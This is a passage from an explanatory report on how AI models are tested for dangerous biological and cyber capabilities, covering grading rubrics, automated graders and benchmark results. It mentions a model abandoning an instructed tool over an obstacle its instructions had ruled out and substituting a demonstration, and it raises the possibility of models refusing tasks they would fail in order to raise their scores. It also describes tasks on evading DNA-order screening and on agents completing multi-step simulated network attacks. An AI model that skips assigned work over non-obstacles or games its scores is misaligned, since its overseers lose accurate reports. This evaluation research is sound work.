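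Persaud and colleagues list the sequence of steps among the rubric-design problems they still had to address. *BioPlanner* (2023), an early method for testing protocol writing, had already warned that software comparing the wording of two texts may miss small differences such as the order of actions. The method uses GPT-4 to convert protocols into pseudocode, a list of named operations laid out like a computer program, which makes the order explicit. A rubric writer who knows which orders matter can also put them into criteria, such as "confirms the value only after the reading has settled". Ten steps form 45 pairs, and a technician could swap many of them without harm, so a rubric that fixed the order of every pair would mark down good protocols.

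The all-or-nothing points are a good choice because human and machine graders agree more when they can't give partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, compares human and machine grades with and without partial credit, using a measure of agreement called macro F1 on which 1 is perfect. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76 with yes-or-no criteria, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when graders could also give partial credit. Part of the gap arises because yes-or-no grading has two labels instead of three. If all labels were equally common, random grading would score about 0.5 with two labels and 0.33 with three. After a correction for chance, agreement is still higher with yes-or-no grading, but the gap is smaller.

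### How far to trust an automated grader

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a second language model instead. In preliminary checks, Persaud and colleagues found that their automated grader matched human experts, but they wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

Dev and colleagues tested several graders on the same 48 prompts. Each prompt came with a response from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and marks for that response from three biologists with doctorates. Dev and colleagues treated the average of the three marks as correct and measured how far each grader's mark was from it, as a percentage of the scoring scale.

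| Grader | Average error, whole rubric at once | Average error, one line at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| People without advanced biology | 18.7% | not tested |

On a ten-line rubric, an error of 12% is a little more than one point per response. The two larger models graded slightly better with the whole rubric, and the smaller ones did better with one line at a time, but only Claude 3.5 Haiku's difference is large enough to distinguish from noise. More elaborate methods, such as having a model first rewrite the rubric in greater detail, did not consistently improve grading. Some test designers prefer grading line by line even with a strong grader. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests whether models can modify published protocols, has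 GPT-5.6 Terra grade each criterion separately so that each mark depends only on that criterion.

GPT-4.1 marked all 48 responses in 16 seconds for about $0.16, while a human grader took four hours and cost $240. Dev and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 is at least as accurate as non-experts, but the evidence is weak. They compared it with three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology. Adjusting for differences between individual graders reduced GPT-4.1's advantage to 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The pilot was also too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about eight points.

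Graders who knew so little biology still came strikingly close to the experts' marks, within 19%. Much of the expertise must be in the rubric. Graders mostly check a response against a list, so if the list leaves out the order of the steps, using a better grader won't correct the omission.

An average error on total marks can also hide mistakes, because a grader that misses one item that is present and credits another that isn't still gets the total right. This matters to an evaluator who has labelled each line by level and wants a separate score for each level, because the grader then has to be right about each line. All 48 responses also came from one weak model, Mistral-7B, and a grader that detects its gaps may miss a subtle error in a fluent answer from a 2026 model. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to validate their graders against experts before using them.

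Machine graders seem to be most accurate when checking whether a protocol is complete. In *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), three experts reviewed a language model's verdicts on 18 protocols. They judged 91.1% of its verdicts on completeness accurate, compared with 80.4% overall and 71.3% on the weakest of the five dimensions. The sample was small and all 18 protocols came from a system built on GPT-4o, so the figures may not hold for protocols written by current models. But a grader with this pattern of errors would be better suited to testing whether the steps are present than whether the protocol is good.

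More recent checks are stricter. For *LabCompiler* (2026), a framework for carrying out written protocols with people and machines, two experts independently marked each sampled response using the same rubric as the machine graders. They didn't know which model had written the response or what mark the machine had given it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state whether they validated an automated grader against experts, against another automated grader or not at all. If experts took part, developers must also report their number and qualifications. Readers can then at least tell whether a high protocol score rests on anything more than one model's grading of another.

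### What a high score supports

A high score on a well-graded test is evidence that a user who names a procedure can get its steps from the model. Getting them may still give the user little uplift if they are easy to find elsewhere. Li and colleagues acknowledge that parts of WMDP's biology section consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled actor can readily find online.

The score doesn't show that the model would have chosen the procedure or noticed that it was failing. A model could get five out of five on the pH rubric and still recommend the electrode for a sample too small to cover it, or accept a morning's results from a meter that had drifted from 7.0 to 7.4, because the prompt tested neither decision. Li and colleagues write that a model with a high WMDP score may lack the reasoning ability to combine what it knows into a working sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance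 on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory trial described earlier, gives some practical grounds for this caution, since language models were already doing well on biology benchmarks at the time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded to the problem by setting longer tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, short questions with one right answer measure existing knowledge effectively, but a model needs more than that to be helpful in science. In AISI's "long-form tasks", a model writes instructions for a user in a scientific setting, and software scores them using guidance written by experts. These tasks measure planning and reasoning as well as knowledge, which makes them more like real assistance. However, a low score is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a forgotten step or bad planning.

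Persaud and colleagues found that scores on their test rose with general reasoning ability, but this does not show that any particular model that knows the steps will also judge the work well. Eleven models are too few to show much, since even a correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. The models also differed in size and age, and developers tend to improve recall and reasoning together from one generation to the next.

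### Using a low score to rule out help

Tests of steps are still worth running because they are cheap and evaluators can repeat them exactly. Ho and Berg consider benchmarks the only type of evaluation whose results are easy to compare numerically over time and between developers. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, enough to keep sampling error below three percentage points either way. An evaluator can therefore run the questions on every version of a model to see whether a change in training has added or removed knowledge.

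Evaluators can also use these tests to rule out a capability. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, and they report that lower-scoring models were less able to do so. Ho and Berg also find poor results reassuring, but they consider good results ambiguous. On this view, evaluators can give every model the cheap test first and save expensive trials for those that score well.

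This no longer helps with the strongest models, because they don't get low scores. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stronger safeguards because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is the level in its policy that covers significant help with such weapons to people with basic technical training. An online essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from denying that their models had dangerous biological capabilities to saying that their best models might have them and relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. Developers can still use a simple test to rule out such capabilities in small models and in models from which they have deliberately removed knowledge.

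Even then, a low score can be misleading. If the model refuses to answer and the scoring software marks the refusal as wrong, the score will understate what the model may know. Someone with access to the model's weights could also retrain it on the missing material, a risk that Li and colleagues recognise. Evaluators should therefore count refusals separately and, if the threat model includes retraining, also test a retrained copy.

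A low score also does less to rule out help for actors who need less from the model. Suppose a model scores 45% on a four-option test. Corrected for guessing, this means it can answer about 27% of the questions. If a novice needs ten separate facts from the model, and the chances of getting each one are independent, the chance that it can supply all ten is 0.27¹⁰, or about two in a million. (The real chance would be higher, since a model that can supply one fact about a technique can likely supply others.) But if a team of experienced technicians needs only one missing detail, the chance is 27%, so the score does very little to rule out help for them.

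The inference also assumes that the steps have to come from the model. A test without search tools measures what the model remembers, but an actor may give it web access or paste in a manual. Similarly, ProtocolQA has models look for errors planted in public protocols, but Ho and Berg point out that a real actor could read the correct version. Someone who already has the instructions may want other help, such as deciding which of two methods suits the equipment or working out why the last batch failed. Poor recall does not prove that a model would be bad at this, particularly given the "ability inversion" that Fang and colleagues describe.

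For ordinary models the risk may be modest, because weak recall usually comes with weak reasoning. But unlearning is meant to separate the two. Li and colleagues' method lowers a model's WMDP score while largely preserving its general abilities, so it could produce a model that has forgotten the steps but can still reason about them once a user supplies them. After unlearning, a low score is also weaker evidence that the model lacks the sensitive knowledge. Li and colleagues expect that removing the proxy knowledge will remove much of the sensitive knowledge too, but training aimed at the proxy could lower the score more than it lowers the danger.

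An evaluator can check for this by giving the unlearned model the steps of a harmless procedure that it was also trained to forget, along with readings from a failed run. If the model can diagnose the fault using the steps but can't recite them unaided, its low score shows only that it can't help people who have no instructions.

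## Testing the choice of procedure

To test whether a model can choose a procedure, an evaluator states the goal and the circumstances but leaves out the method. The circumstances must be detailed enough to determine which methods would work, and the answer key must include all of them, since there is often more than one. The method's name must also not appear elsewhere in the task, for example in the title of a data file.

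A model may also get the right answer only because it always gives the same one. If it recommends the Bradford assay for every sample, it will be right about the earlier question, where the sample contains a reducing agent. An evaluator can catch this by writing questions in pairs that share a goal but differ in one circumstance that changes the right method. In the partner question, the sample contains detergent instead, and the answer is a copper-based assay. On ten such pairs, a model that always recommends Bradford gets ten of the 20 questions right, which looks like partial ability. It scores zero if the evaluator gives a point only when both answers in a pair are right.

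### Choosing biological software

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether AI agents choose suitable software for biological design. The agents could search and browse the web. The study included 32 questions about what programs do, such as which would be most useful for generating protein structures, without specifying a protein or purpose. Another 29 questions described a scenario, with a goal and details such as the organism or protein involved.

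The researchers asked each question in two formats. In one, the agent picked from a list of 53 programs, shown by name only. In the other, it had to name a program without a list, and biologists on the research team decided which answers were suitable and specific enough to count. They ran the resulting 122 prompts three times on each of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With 53 options, guessing gets about 2% when one program is right and under 6% when three are, so the scores need almost no correction for luck.

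Many models scored at or near 80% on the questions about what programs do, in both formats. All seven did worse on the scenarios, where many scores were between about 30% and 70%.

Under the sorting rule, the questions about what programs do test task-level knowledge, even though they look like tests of selection, because they don't describe a case that the program must fit. The scenarios test selection if their details affect the answer. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because Lee and colleagues keep the questions private to reuse them. If the details do matter, models probably know what the programs do but are worse at choosing between them.

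However, the models may have scored lower because the scenarios were harder. Lee and colleagues warn of this possibility, as they wrote the scenarios separately instead of adding details to the existing questions. They also had no human scores for comparison. A similar drop in experts' scores would have suggested that the scenarios were harder for everyone.

The question sets are small as well. For a model that scores 80% on 32 questions and 50% on 29, the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, so a gap of 30 points is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 80% to 70% could easily be. The fact that all seven models' scores fell is not strong confirmation, because the models all answered the same 29 scenarios, and an unusually hard set would have lowered every score.

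Refusals could also have caused part of the drop. The scenarios involved some risk, and closed-weight models often refused them or triggered a content filter. Lee and colleagues counted both as failures. A model that refused 40% of the scenarios and got 80% of the rest right would score only 48%, even if its ability to choose a procedure had not changed. But refusals can't explain the whole drop, because models that answered all or nearly all of the questions also did noticeably worse on the scenarios.

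The drop is therefore probably real, but its cause is uncertain. A better comparison would pair each question about what a program does with a scenario that calls for the same program. A model that got only the first right would know the program but fail to see that the scenario needed it. Even matched scenarios might be harder for some unrelated reason. To investigate that, evaluators would need a statistical method such as item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale.

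Lee and colleagues conclude that if choosing a tool is a bottleneck, current models can help people past it. They point out that a user could leave out the context and ask only for a program with certain features. This would turn a scenario into the kind of question on which models score near 80%. However, the user would still have to work out which features the goal requires, which is a large part of choosing a tool. The study is therefore better evidence of help for a biologist who knows what kind of program she needs than for someone who has only a goal. It may still underestimate the help available to both, because each agent received a single prompt, while real users can ask follow-up questions.

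### Adding detail to the prompt

Lee and colleagues also had agents operate two biological programs, using prompts that gave increasing amounts of biological information to represent users with increasing expertise. They ran each prompt ten times per model.

In the most harmless of these tasks, agents used a protein-design program to alter green fluorescent protein, which laboratories use as a glowing marker. The shortest prompt described the task and identified the protein. Longer prompts added advice on how to approach the task, then details such as the protein's length, and finally a full list of the amino acids to leave unchanged. Agents that knew the length stopped making a common mistake, and agents with the list kept the right amino acids in nearly all the attempts that passed the basic checks.

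The full list also changed what the task measured, because agents no longer had to decide which parts of the protein mattered and only had to follow instructions. Without the list, they often protected only some of the parts that mattered.

In the other three combinations of program and protein, extra detail did not reliably help. In one, the agents did worse as the prompts became more detailed. Their most common mistake was to take all their data from one database when the complete sequence was in another. Lee and colleagues suspect that the added details, which concerned the first database, distracted the agents. Refusals by two of the strongest models make this result hard to interpret. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a longer prompt makes a task easier, or that a poor result with a short prompt is due only to missing information.

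Because these prompts named the program, they mostly tested whether agents could carry out a procedure, but agents still had some choices to make. Grok 4.3 often gave up on the protein-design program when it found that the computer had no graphics processors, although its instructions had said that it had the resources to run the program without them. It then wrote a demonstration that didn't use the program. An evaluator who had labelled the whole task "task-level" would have taken this as a sign that Grok couldn't operate the program, when it had made a bad decision about whether to use it.

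### Grading the result

In *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) judged agents' choices of procedure by their results. The benchmark covers the public-health work of analysing genetic sequences from sources such as patients and wastewater to identify the pathogens present. Each of its 100 tasks gives the agent raw data and states what it has to decide and how to format the answer, but not how to do the analysis. The agent works on a computer with the usual analysis programs installed, and software compares its final answer with a key.

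The designers had to remove every identifying clue from the data, because an agent could often guess the organism from a file name alone and report the expected answer without doing any analysis.

Bhasin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. They ran each combination three times on every task, for about 4,800 runs in total. The two best combinations, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in different harnesses, each answered correctly in 50.2% of the attempts that could be graded. The average across all 16 was 41%.

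Bhasin and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that agents almost always used the right programs. The mistakes were in related decisions, such as which reference sequences to compare the data with, where to set a cut-off, and how to adjust the counts so that samples were comparable. They give no figures for this pattern, so it is unclear how often each kind of decision went wrong.

This seems to conflict with RAND's finding that agents were poor at choosing programs for a scenario. The results may differ because RAND's agents had to choose among 53 specialised programs or name one unaided, whereas the surveillance agents had a standard set already installed. Most of the surveillance agents' difficult choices came after they had chosen a program. Setting a cut-off, for example, is part of choosing the procedure if the value depends on the organism and the type of sample, but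 only task-level knowledge if the value is the same for every sample. A test that stops once the agent has named a program misses those later choices.

### What outcome grading hides

Bhasin and colleagues used outcome grading, which scores only the final result. The alternative, process grading, scores how the agent reached it. Suppose an AI agent in a laboratory has to measure the protein concentration of a sample that contains 2.0 milligrams of protein per millilitre and a reducing agent, and the evaluator accepts any answer within 10% of the true value.

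| What the agent did | Answer | Outcome grade | Sound choice of method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the Bradford assay correctly | 1.9 | Pass | Yes |
| Removed the reducing agent, then used the BCA assay | 2.1 | Pass | Yes |
| Used the BCA assay without removing it | 3.8 | Fail | No |
| Did the same on a half-strength sample and forgot to double the answer | 1.9 | Pass | No |
| Used the Bradford assay and misplaced the decimal point | 0.19 | Fail | Yes |

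Outcome grading gives credit for removing the reducing agent even if the evaluator never thought of that approach. It is quick and repeatable, and an AI agent can't earn points by merely mentioning the right considerations. But it passes an AI agent whose two mistakes cancelled out, and fails one that chose a good procedure but made a mistake carrying it out. Bhasin and colleagues reduce the risk of lucky passes by requiring every part of an answer to be correct.

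An outcome score also doesn't show where an agent is weak. If a task depends on five independent choices and an agent gets each one right 87% of the time, it will get all five right about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). An agent that always gets the first four right and gets the fifth right half the time will also pass half the time. More training on the fifth choice would fix the second agent's problem but barely help the first. A user who could make that choice herself would get far more from the second agent than from the first.

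Process grading could distinguish these agents, but it needs a list of acceptable choices, and an incomplete list would penalise the agent that removed the reducing agent. It also depends on what the record contains. When Lee and colleagues used language models to grade the records of agents working with the two programs, Grok scored notably low on many points because it had written down so little of its reasoning. For the protein-design task, they had a more dependable check, in which the program logged when an agent used its main functions. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the agent used the functions well.

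An evaluator could combine the two by asking the agent to state its method before it starts, then scoring the method and the result separately. This instruction might improve the agent's choices by making it reason about them first, so some runs should leave it out.

Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals. Bhasin and colleagues leave them out of the calculation, whereas RAND counts them as failures. A model that refuses 30 of 100 tasks and gets 35 of the others right scores 50% by the first method and 35% by the second. The first method is closer to a measure of ability, but it scores models on different tasks, and a model could raise its score by refusing tasks it would fail. Bhasin and colleagues saw no sign of models doing this. They found that OpenAI's models refused 27 to 29% of the tasks in one harness and only 8 to 9% in another, so a refusal rate partly reflects the harness.

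The largest limitation of outcome grading is that it needs an answer that experts agree on. Bhasin and colleagues left out tasks without one, although they say much real surveillance work has no single agreed method or answer. Their scores therefore cover only choices that lead to a checkable result.

### An open method or a new one

Software also checks the finished product in *ABC-Bench*, the biosecurity benchmark for agents, but only one of its three tasks lets the agent choose the main method. Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot both specify Gibson Assembly, a standard laboratory technique for joining pieces of DNA, though the agent still needs skill to design the pieces or program the robot. The third task, Screening Evasion, concerns the safety checks that DNA sellers run on orders. It specifies what the product must achieve and leaves the method open.

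The scores fit the idea that models are weaker when a task does not specify the method. Several models got perfect scores on at least one task that specifies the method, while the best score on the open task was 0.78. Three of the four models that rarely refused had their lowest score on the open task, and the fourth had its lowest score on both the open task and the robot task. Three newer models refused the open task every time, so their ability at it is unknown.

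However, the open task isn't a clean test of the ability to choose a procedure, because it has no published protocol. Choosing usually means picking an existing procedure, but here the agent had to devise its own. In the revised Bloom taxonomy, this is closer to "create" than to "implement". A model could be poor at inventing methods and still be very good at telling a technician which known assay suits her sample.

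The benchmark's human scores are also hard to interpret. Biologists with programming experience averaged 0.33 on Fragment Design, 0.22 on the open task and 0.20 on the robot task. By this measure the open task was no harder than the robot task, so difficulty alone may not explain why most models did worse on the open task. But the participants had to write code for every task, and the benchmark's designers acknowledge that an expert would normally do the two design tasks with a dedicated design tool or by hand. The participants could not choose their procedure as experts usually do, so their low scores may reflect weak programming skills more than a poor grasp of biology.

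### Long chains of steps

An agent can fail a long task either by choosing the wrong thing to do or by making a fatal mistake while carrying out a choice. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

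AISI describes its simulated networks as containing weaknesses that experts have arranged into chains. A route therefore exists, and an agent might find it through persistence rather than good choices. AISI says each network requires "sustained planning and execution capability", but a single completion rate can't separate planning from execution.

Small gains in the reliability of each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a 32-step task. If every step were equally likely to succeed and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% to finish six in ten. The newer version of Mythos Preview could therefore have doubled its completion rate by making fewer slips, without getting better at choosing procedures.

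There is some evidence that endurance helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of earlier models, found that raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) improved performance by up to 59%. The operator needed no extra skill. But an agent can also use a larger allowance to choose an approach by trying one after another. This works well when failed attempts have no consequences, and AISI's 32-step test had no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. Someone with only enough material for two attempts could not choose this way, so the same model might be much less useful to them.

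*AgentCyberRange* (2026) also reports that agents struggled with long sequences and that results varied a lot from run to run. An agent that sometimes finishes must be able to do every step, so its failures are more likely to come from slips or bad choices than from missing knowledge. The AI security company Irregular based its benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, on the observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a branch or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate risk, but such tests would seem to overestimate it, since hiding these failures makes a model look more capable than it is.

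AISI's later test, Zero Energy, is better evidence about choice because its designers did not build in a route to the objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents received only an objective. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, in results published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI also observed the two successful models forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. This is evidence about how they worked, which the completion rate alone would not show.

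Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar improvement on tasks that give an objective but no set path. The success rate on the easy ones rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. But success also rose on Irregular's narrowly specified tasks, so better execution could explain part of the gain.

Zero Energy doesn't isolate the choice of procedure either. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that it had stronger security controls than the 32-step test as well as no planted route, so the two tests differ in more than one way. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so success still depended on sustaining a long run.

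To test whether an agent struggles more with choosing a procedure or with carrying it out, an evaluator could run the same simulation with and without the procedure written out. Both versions would require the agent to carry out a long chain of steps, but only the second would require it to work out the procedure. If the agent finished eight of ten attempts with the procedure and three of ten without it, choosing would be the more likely obstacle. If it finished three of ten either way, execution would be the more likely obstacle. Ten attempts at each version would be too few to detect a much smaller gap.

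## Testing supervisory judgement

Supervisory judgement takes at least four skills. Evaluators should test them separately, because a candidate can be good at one and poor at another.

| Skill | What the evaluator supplies | What the candidate decides |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a failure | A procedure and a bad result | What went wrong |
| Judging evidence | Results that may conflict or be incomplete | Whether they support a conclusion yet |
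| Reviewing a plan | A proposal that nobody has carried out | Whether it can answer the question, and which flaws matter |
| Deciding what to pursue | A goal, a budget and the results so far | Whether to continue, change course or stop |

Interpreting the sixth protein sample described earlier, which read twice as high as the other five, requires diagnosing whether the buffer or protein caused the high reading and judging whether one odd reading is enough to act on. The skills lower in the table are harder to test because the evaluator may not know the right answer. Nobody can be sure, for example, whether an abandoned research project would have worked, whereas an evaluator who plants an error in a procedure knows what the error is.

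### Diagnosing a failure

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT, 2025) consists of written laboratory problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a set of 322 questions. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question gives a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. To get credit, the candidate must select every true statement and no false ones. Marking statements at random therefore rarely works, succeeding one time in 16 on a question with four statements and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten.

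*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the VCT as covering laboratory methods as well as troubleshooting, so not every question tests diagnosis. It also describes the test as measuring practical knowledge rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Scores from different developers may not be comparable. Beam's developers count 279 questions in the full test and used only the 107 that need no image.

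ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests diagnosis more directly. The question writers take a published protocol, introduce a serious error, describe the result of following it, and ask how to fix the procedure. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder successor, ProtocolQA2, with 125 questions on longer protocols, some of them unpublished. The writers must choose an error that would unambiguously spoil the result. The prompt includes an instruction to name only one error, because models tend to suggest several changes at once.

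A harmless question of this kind might use the BCA assay. In the altered protocol, the technician warms the standards but leaves the samples at room temperature. A control sample of known concentration then reads 40% too low. The expected answer is to incubate everything together, since the colour develops faster in the warm tubes. But the control would also read low if someone had diluted the samples and forgotten to correct for it. A candidate who gave that answer would score nothing despite reasoning well. The question writer can prevent this by adding a fact that rules out dilution, but only if they have thought of that explanation.

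Planting the error gives the evaluator a known answer but makes the test somewhat less realistic. If the protocol is public, a model may remember the original and spot the altered line without working out why the experiment failed. Under the sorting rule, such a question still counts as a test of supervisory judgement but is marked "printed".

The candidate also knows that there is an error to find, whereas a technician at work has to notice it. Suppose an evaluator mixes 50 faulty protocols with 50 sound ones whose results are only slightly off. One model reports an error in 48 of the faulty protocols and 40 of the sound ones. Another reports an error in 38 of the faulty protocols and five of the sound ones. The first model scores higher on the faulty protocols alone, 48 to 38, but over all 100 it judges 58 correctly and the second judges 83 correctly.

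### Comparing models with experts

Both VCT and ProtocolQA involve troubleshooting, yet GPT-6 Astra scored far above the experts on VCT and below them on ProtocolQA. OpenAI ran both tests and two of its own because it regards tacit knowledge and troubleshooting as a main barrier for novices.

| Test | Format | Expert reference score | Astra | Astra if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
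| VCT questions | Select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One of four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

For the last test, the reference score is what the experts would get if they always gave their most common answer. For the others, it is the 80th percentile of expert scores. The average virologist scored 22.1% on VCT. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra, which scored 57.8% with refusals excluded, close to OpenAI's result.

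Astra would still score below 54% on ProtocolQA if every refusal were counted as correct, so refusals don't explain that result. On the tacit-knowledge test, however, whether Astra beats the experts' consensus depends on how refusals and partial answers are counted. It got 38 of the 60 questions right and refused or only partly answered another 16. Excluding those 16, it got 38 of 44 right, or 86%, just above the consensus.

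Astra scored 25 points above the experts' reference score on VCT and 13 points below it on ProtocolQA, a swing of about 37 points. Most of the swing comes from the experts, who scored 23 points higher on ProtocolQA than on VCT, while Astra scored 14 points lower.

VCT's all-or-nothing scoring probably accounts for some of that. If judgements are independent, an expert who judges 78% of statements correctly gets a six-statement question fully right only 22% of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22), while a model that judges 91% correctly does so 57% of the time. The scoring thus widens a 13-point gap to 35 points.

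The rest may be due to the content. OpenAI calls ProtocolQA's errors "egregious", and they occur in common protocols. The 19 scientists who provided the expert scores all had doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, so they may well have made or seen similar mistakes.

Astra's poor result is harder to explain. It might be weaker at writing answers than at judging statements, or it might struggle with protocols in general. Neither explanation is enough on its own, because Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench, which also requires short written answers about faulty protocols. The errors there are subtler than ProtocolQA's, and the experts' reference score was accordingly lower. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online, with three questions on each.

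The answer key may be part of the reason. An error that spoils an experiment can have several plausible fixes, and a model that proposes a good one may be marked wrong because the key lists another. To check this, OpenAI could give experts a sample of the rejected answers, without saying who wrote them, and ask whether each would have fixed the procedure. It could also ask the same experts and model the same questions in both formats, to separate the effect of format from that of content.

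The expert panels are also small. The 80th percentile is roughly the fourth-best score among the 19 scientists who took ProtocolQA, and it lies between the second- and third-best scores among the 12 who took TroubleshootingBench. One or two different recruits could have moved either reference score by several points. Astra's score on ProtocolQA's 108 questions has a standard error of nearly five points. Its 13-point shortfall is probably real for this panel, but another panel might have produced a lower reference score.

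As on VCT, models are well ahead of experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which also covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives an expert average of 31.0% on this test, and SecureBio measured Astra at 65.9%. These results are good evidence that current models can diagnose many laboratory failures from a written description. However, someone still has to observe the failure and describe it accurately, and a novice may leave out a crucial detail.

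### Judging whether the evidence is enough

After a diagnosis, a supervisor often has to decide whether the results are good enough to act on. *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tests agents on biological data that can be noisy, incomplete or contradictory. Eight experts built 111 tasks from published datasets on viruses, bacteria, toxins and a few other systems. The agent gets the data and a question but no internet access, and has to decide how to analyse the data. Software checks the answer, for example by testing whether a number falls within a set tolerance or whether the agent chose the right category.

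The evaluation covered 22 combinations of model and harness, each run three times on every task, for a total of 7,326 runs. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 50.3% of the attempts it didn't refuse, and the average across combinations was 37.6%. If refusals count as failures, Opus 5 falls to 42.3% and Grok 4.6 leads with 44.1%.

These totals mix procedure selection with supervisory judgement, because an agent can fail by choosing a poor analysis or by trusting poor data. Individual tasks are more informative. In one, the agent must decide whether to reject an antibody because a new variant of the COVID-19 virus may escape it. Three measurements indicate that the antibody binds weakly, and a different kind of measurement indicates that it binds strongly. The data can't show whether the variant escapes or one type of measurement is misleading, so the right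 decision is to wait for another experiment.

Nearly every agent rejected the antibody. Opus 5 was wrong in all eight gradable runs, although it often named the missing experiment before rejecting the antibody. Only GPT-5.6 Luna regularly waited, doing so in five of six runs.

Luna was otherwise among the weakest models, with overall pass rates of 25 to 27%. It may have understood the problem, or it may simply tend to defer decisions, in which case it would pass this task but fail tasks where the data are sufficient. One task can't distinguish these explanations. A paired version could, by giving the agent the same data with and without the result of the confirmatory experiment and checking that it decides only when it has the result.

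Other tasks required agents to check the quality of the data. In one, the measurements' error bars differed more than a hundredfold. Agents that judged each measurement against its own error bar did well, and Opus 5 passed all nine runs. GPT-5.5 and Luna used a single cut-off for all measurements, mistook noise for a real effect and failed all six of their runs. Another task used a simulation whose output is unreliable until it settles. Opus 5 discarded the early output and passed all nine runs, while Opus 4.8 averaged over the whole simulation and passed two of six.

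Opus 5 could therefore recognise unreliable data but not hold back when reliable data were insufficient. However, Wang and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations after reading selected runs. Across the 22 tasks they classify as data quality or methodology, agents passed 37.4%, almost exactly the average for the whole benchmark, so there is no sign that checking data is unusually hard for agents.

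Wang and colleagues chose tasks based on mistakes they had already seen agents make, so the benchmark is deliberately hard. The best score of 50.3% therefore does not mean that agents misjudge half of all biological evidence. Wang and colleagues report no human scores, and experts might also have rejected the antibody.

### Reviewing a plan

A plan can be useless even if every step in it is correct. Suppose a technician wants to know whether a treatment changes protein levels, and she plans to measure 20 untreated samples on Monday and 20 treated ones on Tuesday. Any difference in temperature or reagents between the two days would then look like an effect of the treatment. Measuring some of each group on both days would avoid this. Spotting the problem is a different skill from diagnosis because the reviewer has to do it before there is a bad result to explain.

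Laurent and colleagues test something similar with SourceQuality, a set of 150 questions about whether finished studies were fit for a purpose. They took the material from 100 systematic reviews, surveys of medical evidence in which experts record the studies they excluded and why. Each question identifies a study and a research question and asks why the experts excluded the study. The candidate gets no checklist, because real studies often have flaws that no checklist anticipates.

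Since the question reveals the verdict, it tests whether a model can explain a rejection, not whether it would have rejected the study. A model that would have approved every study could still score well. Evaluators could fix this by adding studies the experts accepted and asking for a verdict before a reason. They would also need to allow for studies with several serious flaws, where a model might name one that the experts noticed but didn't record.

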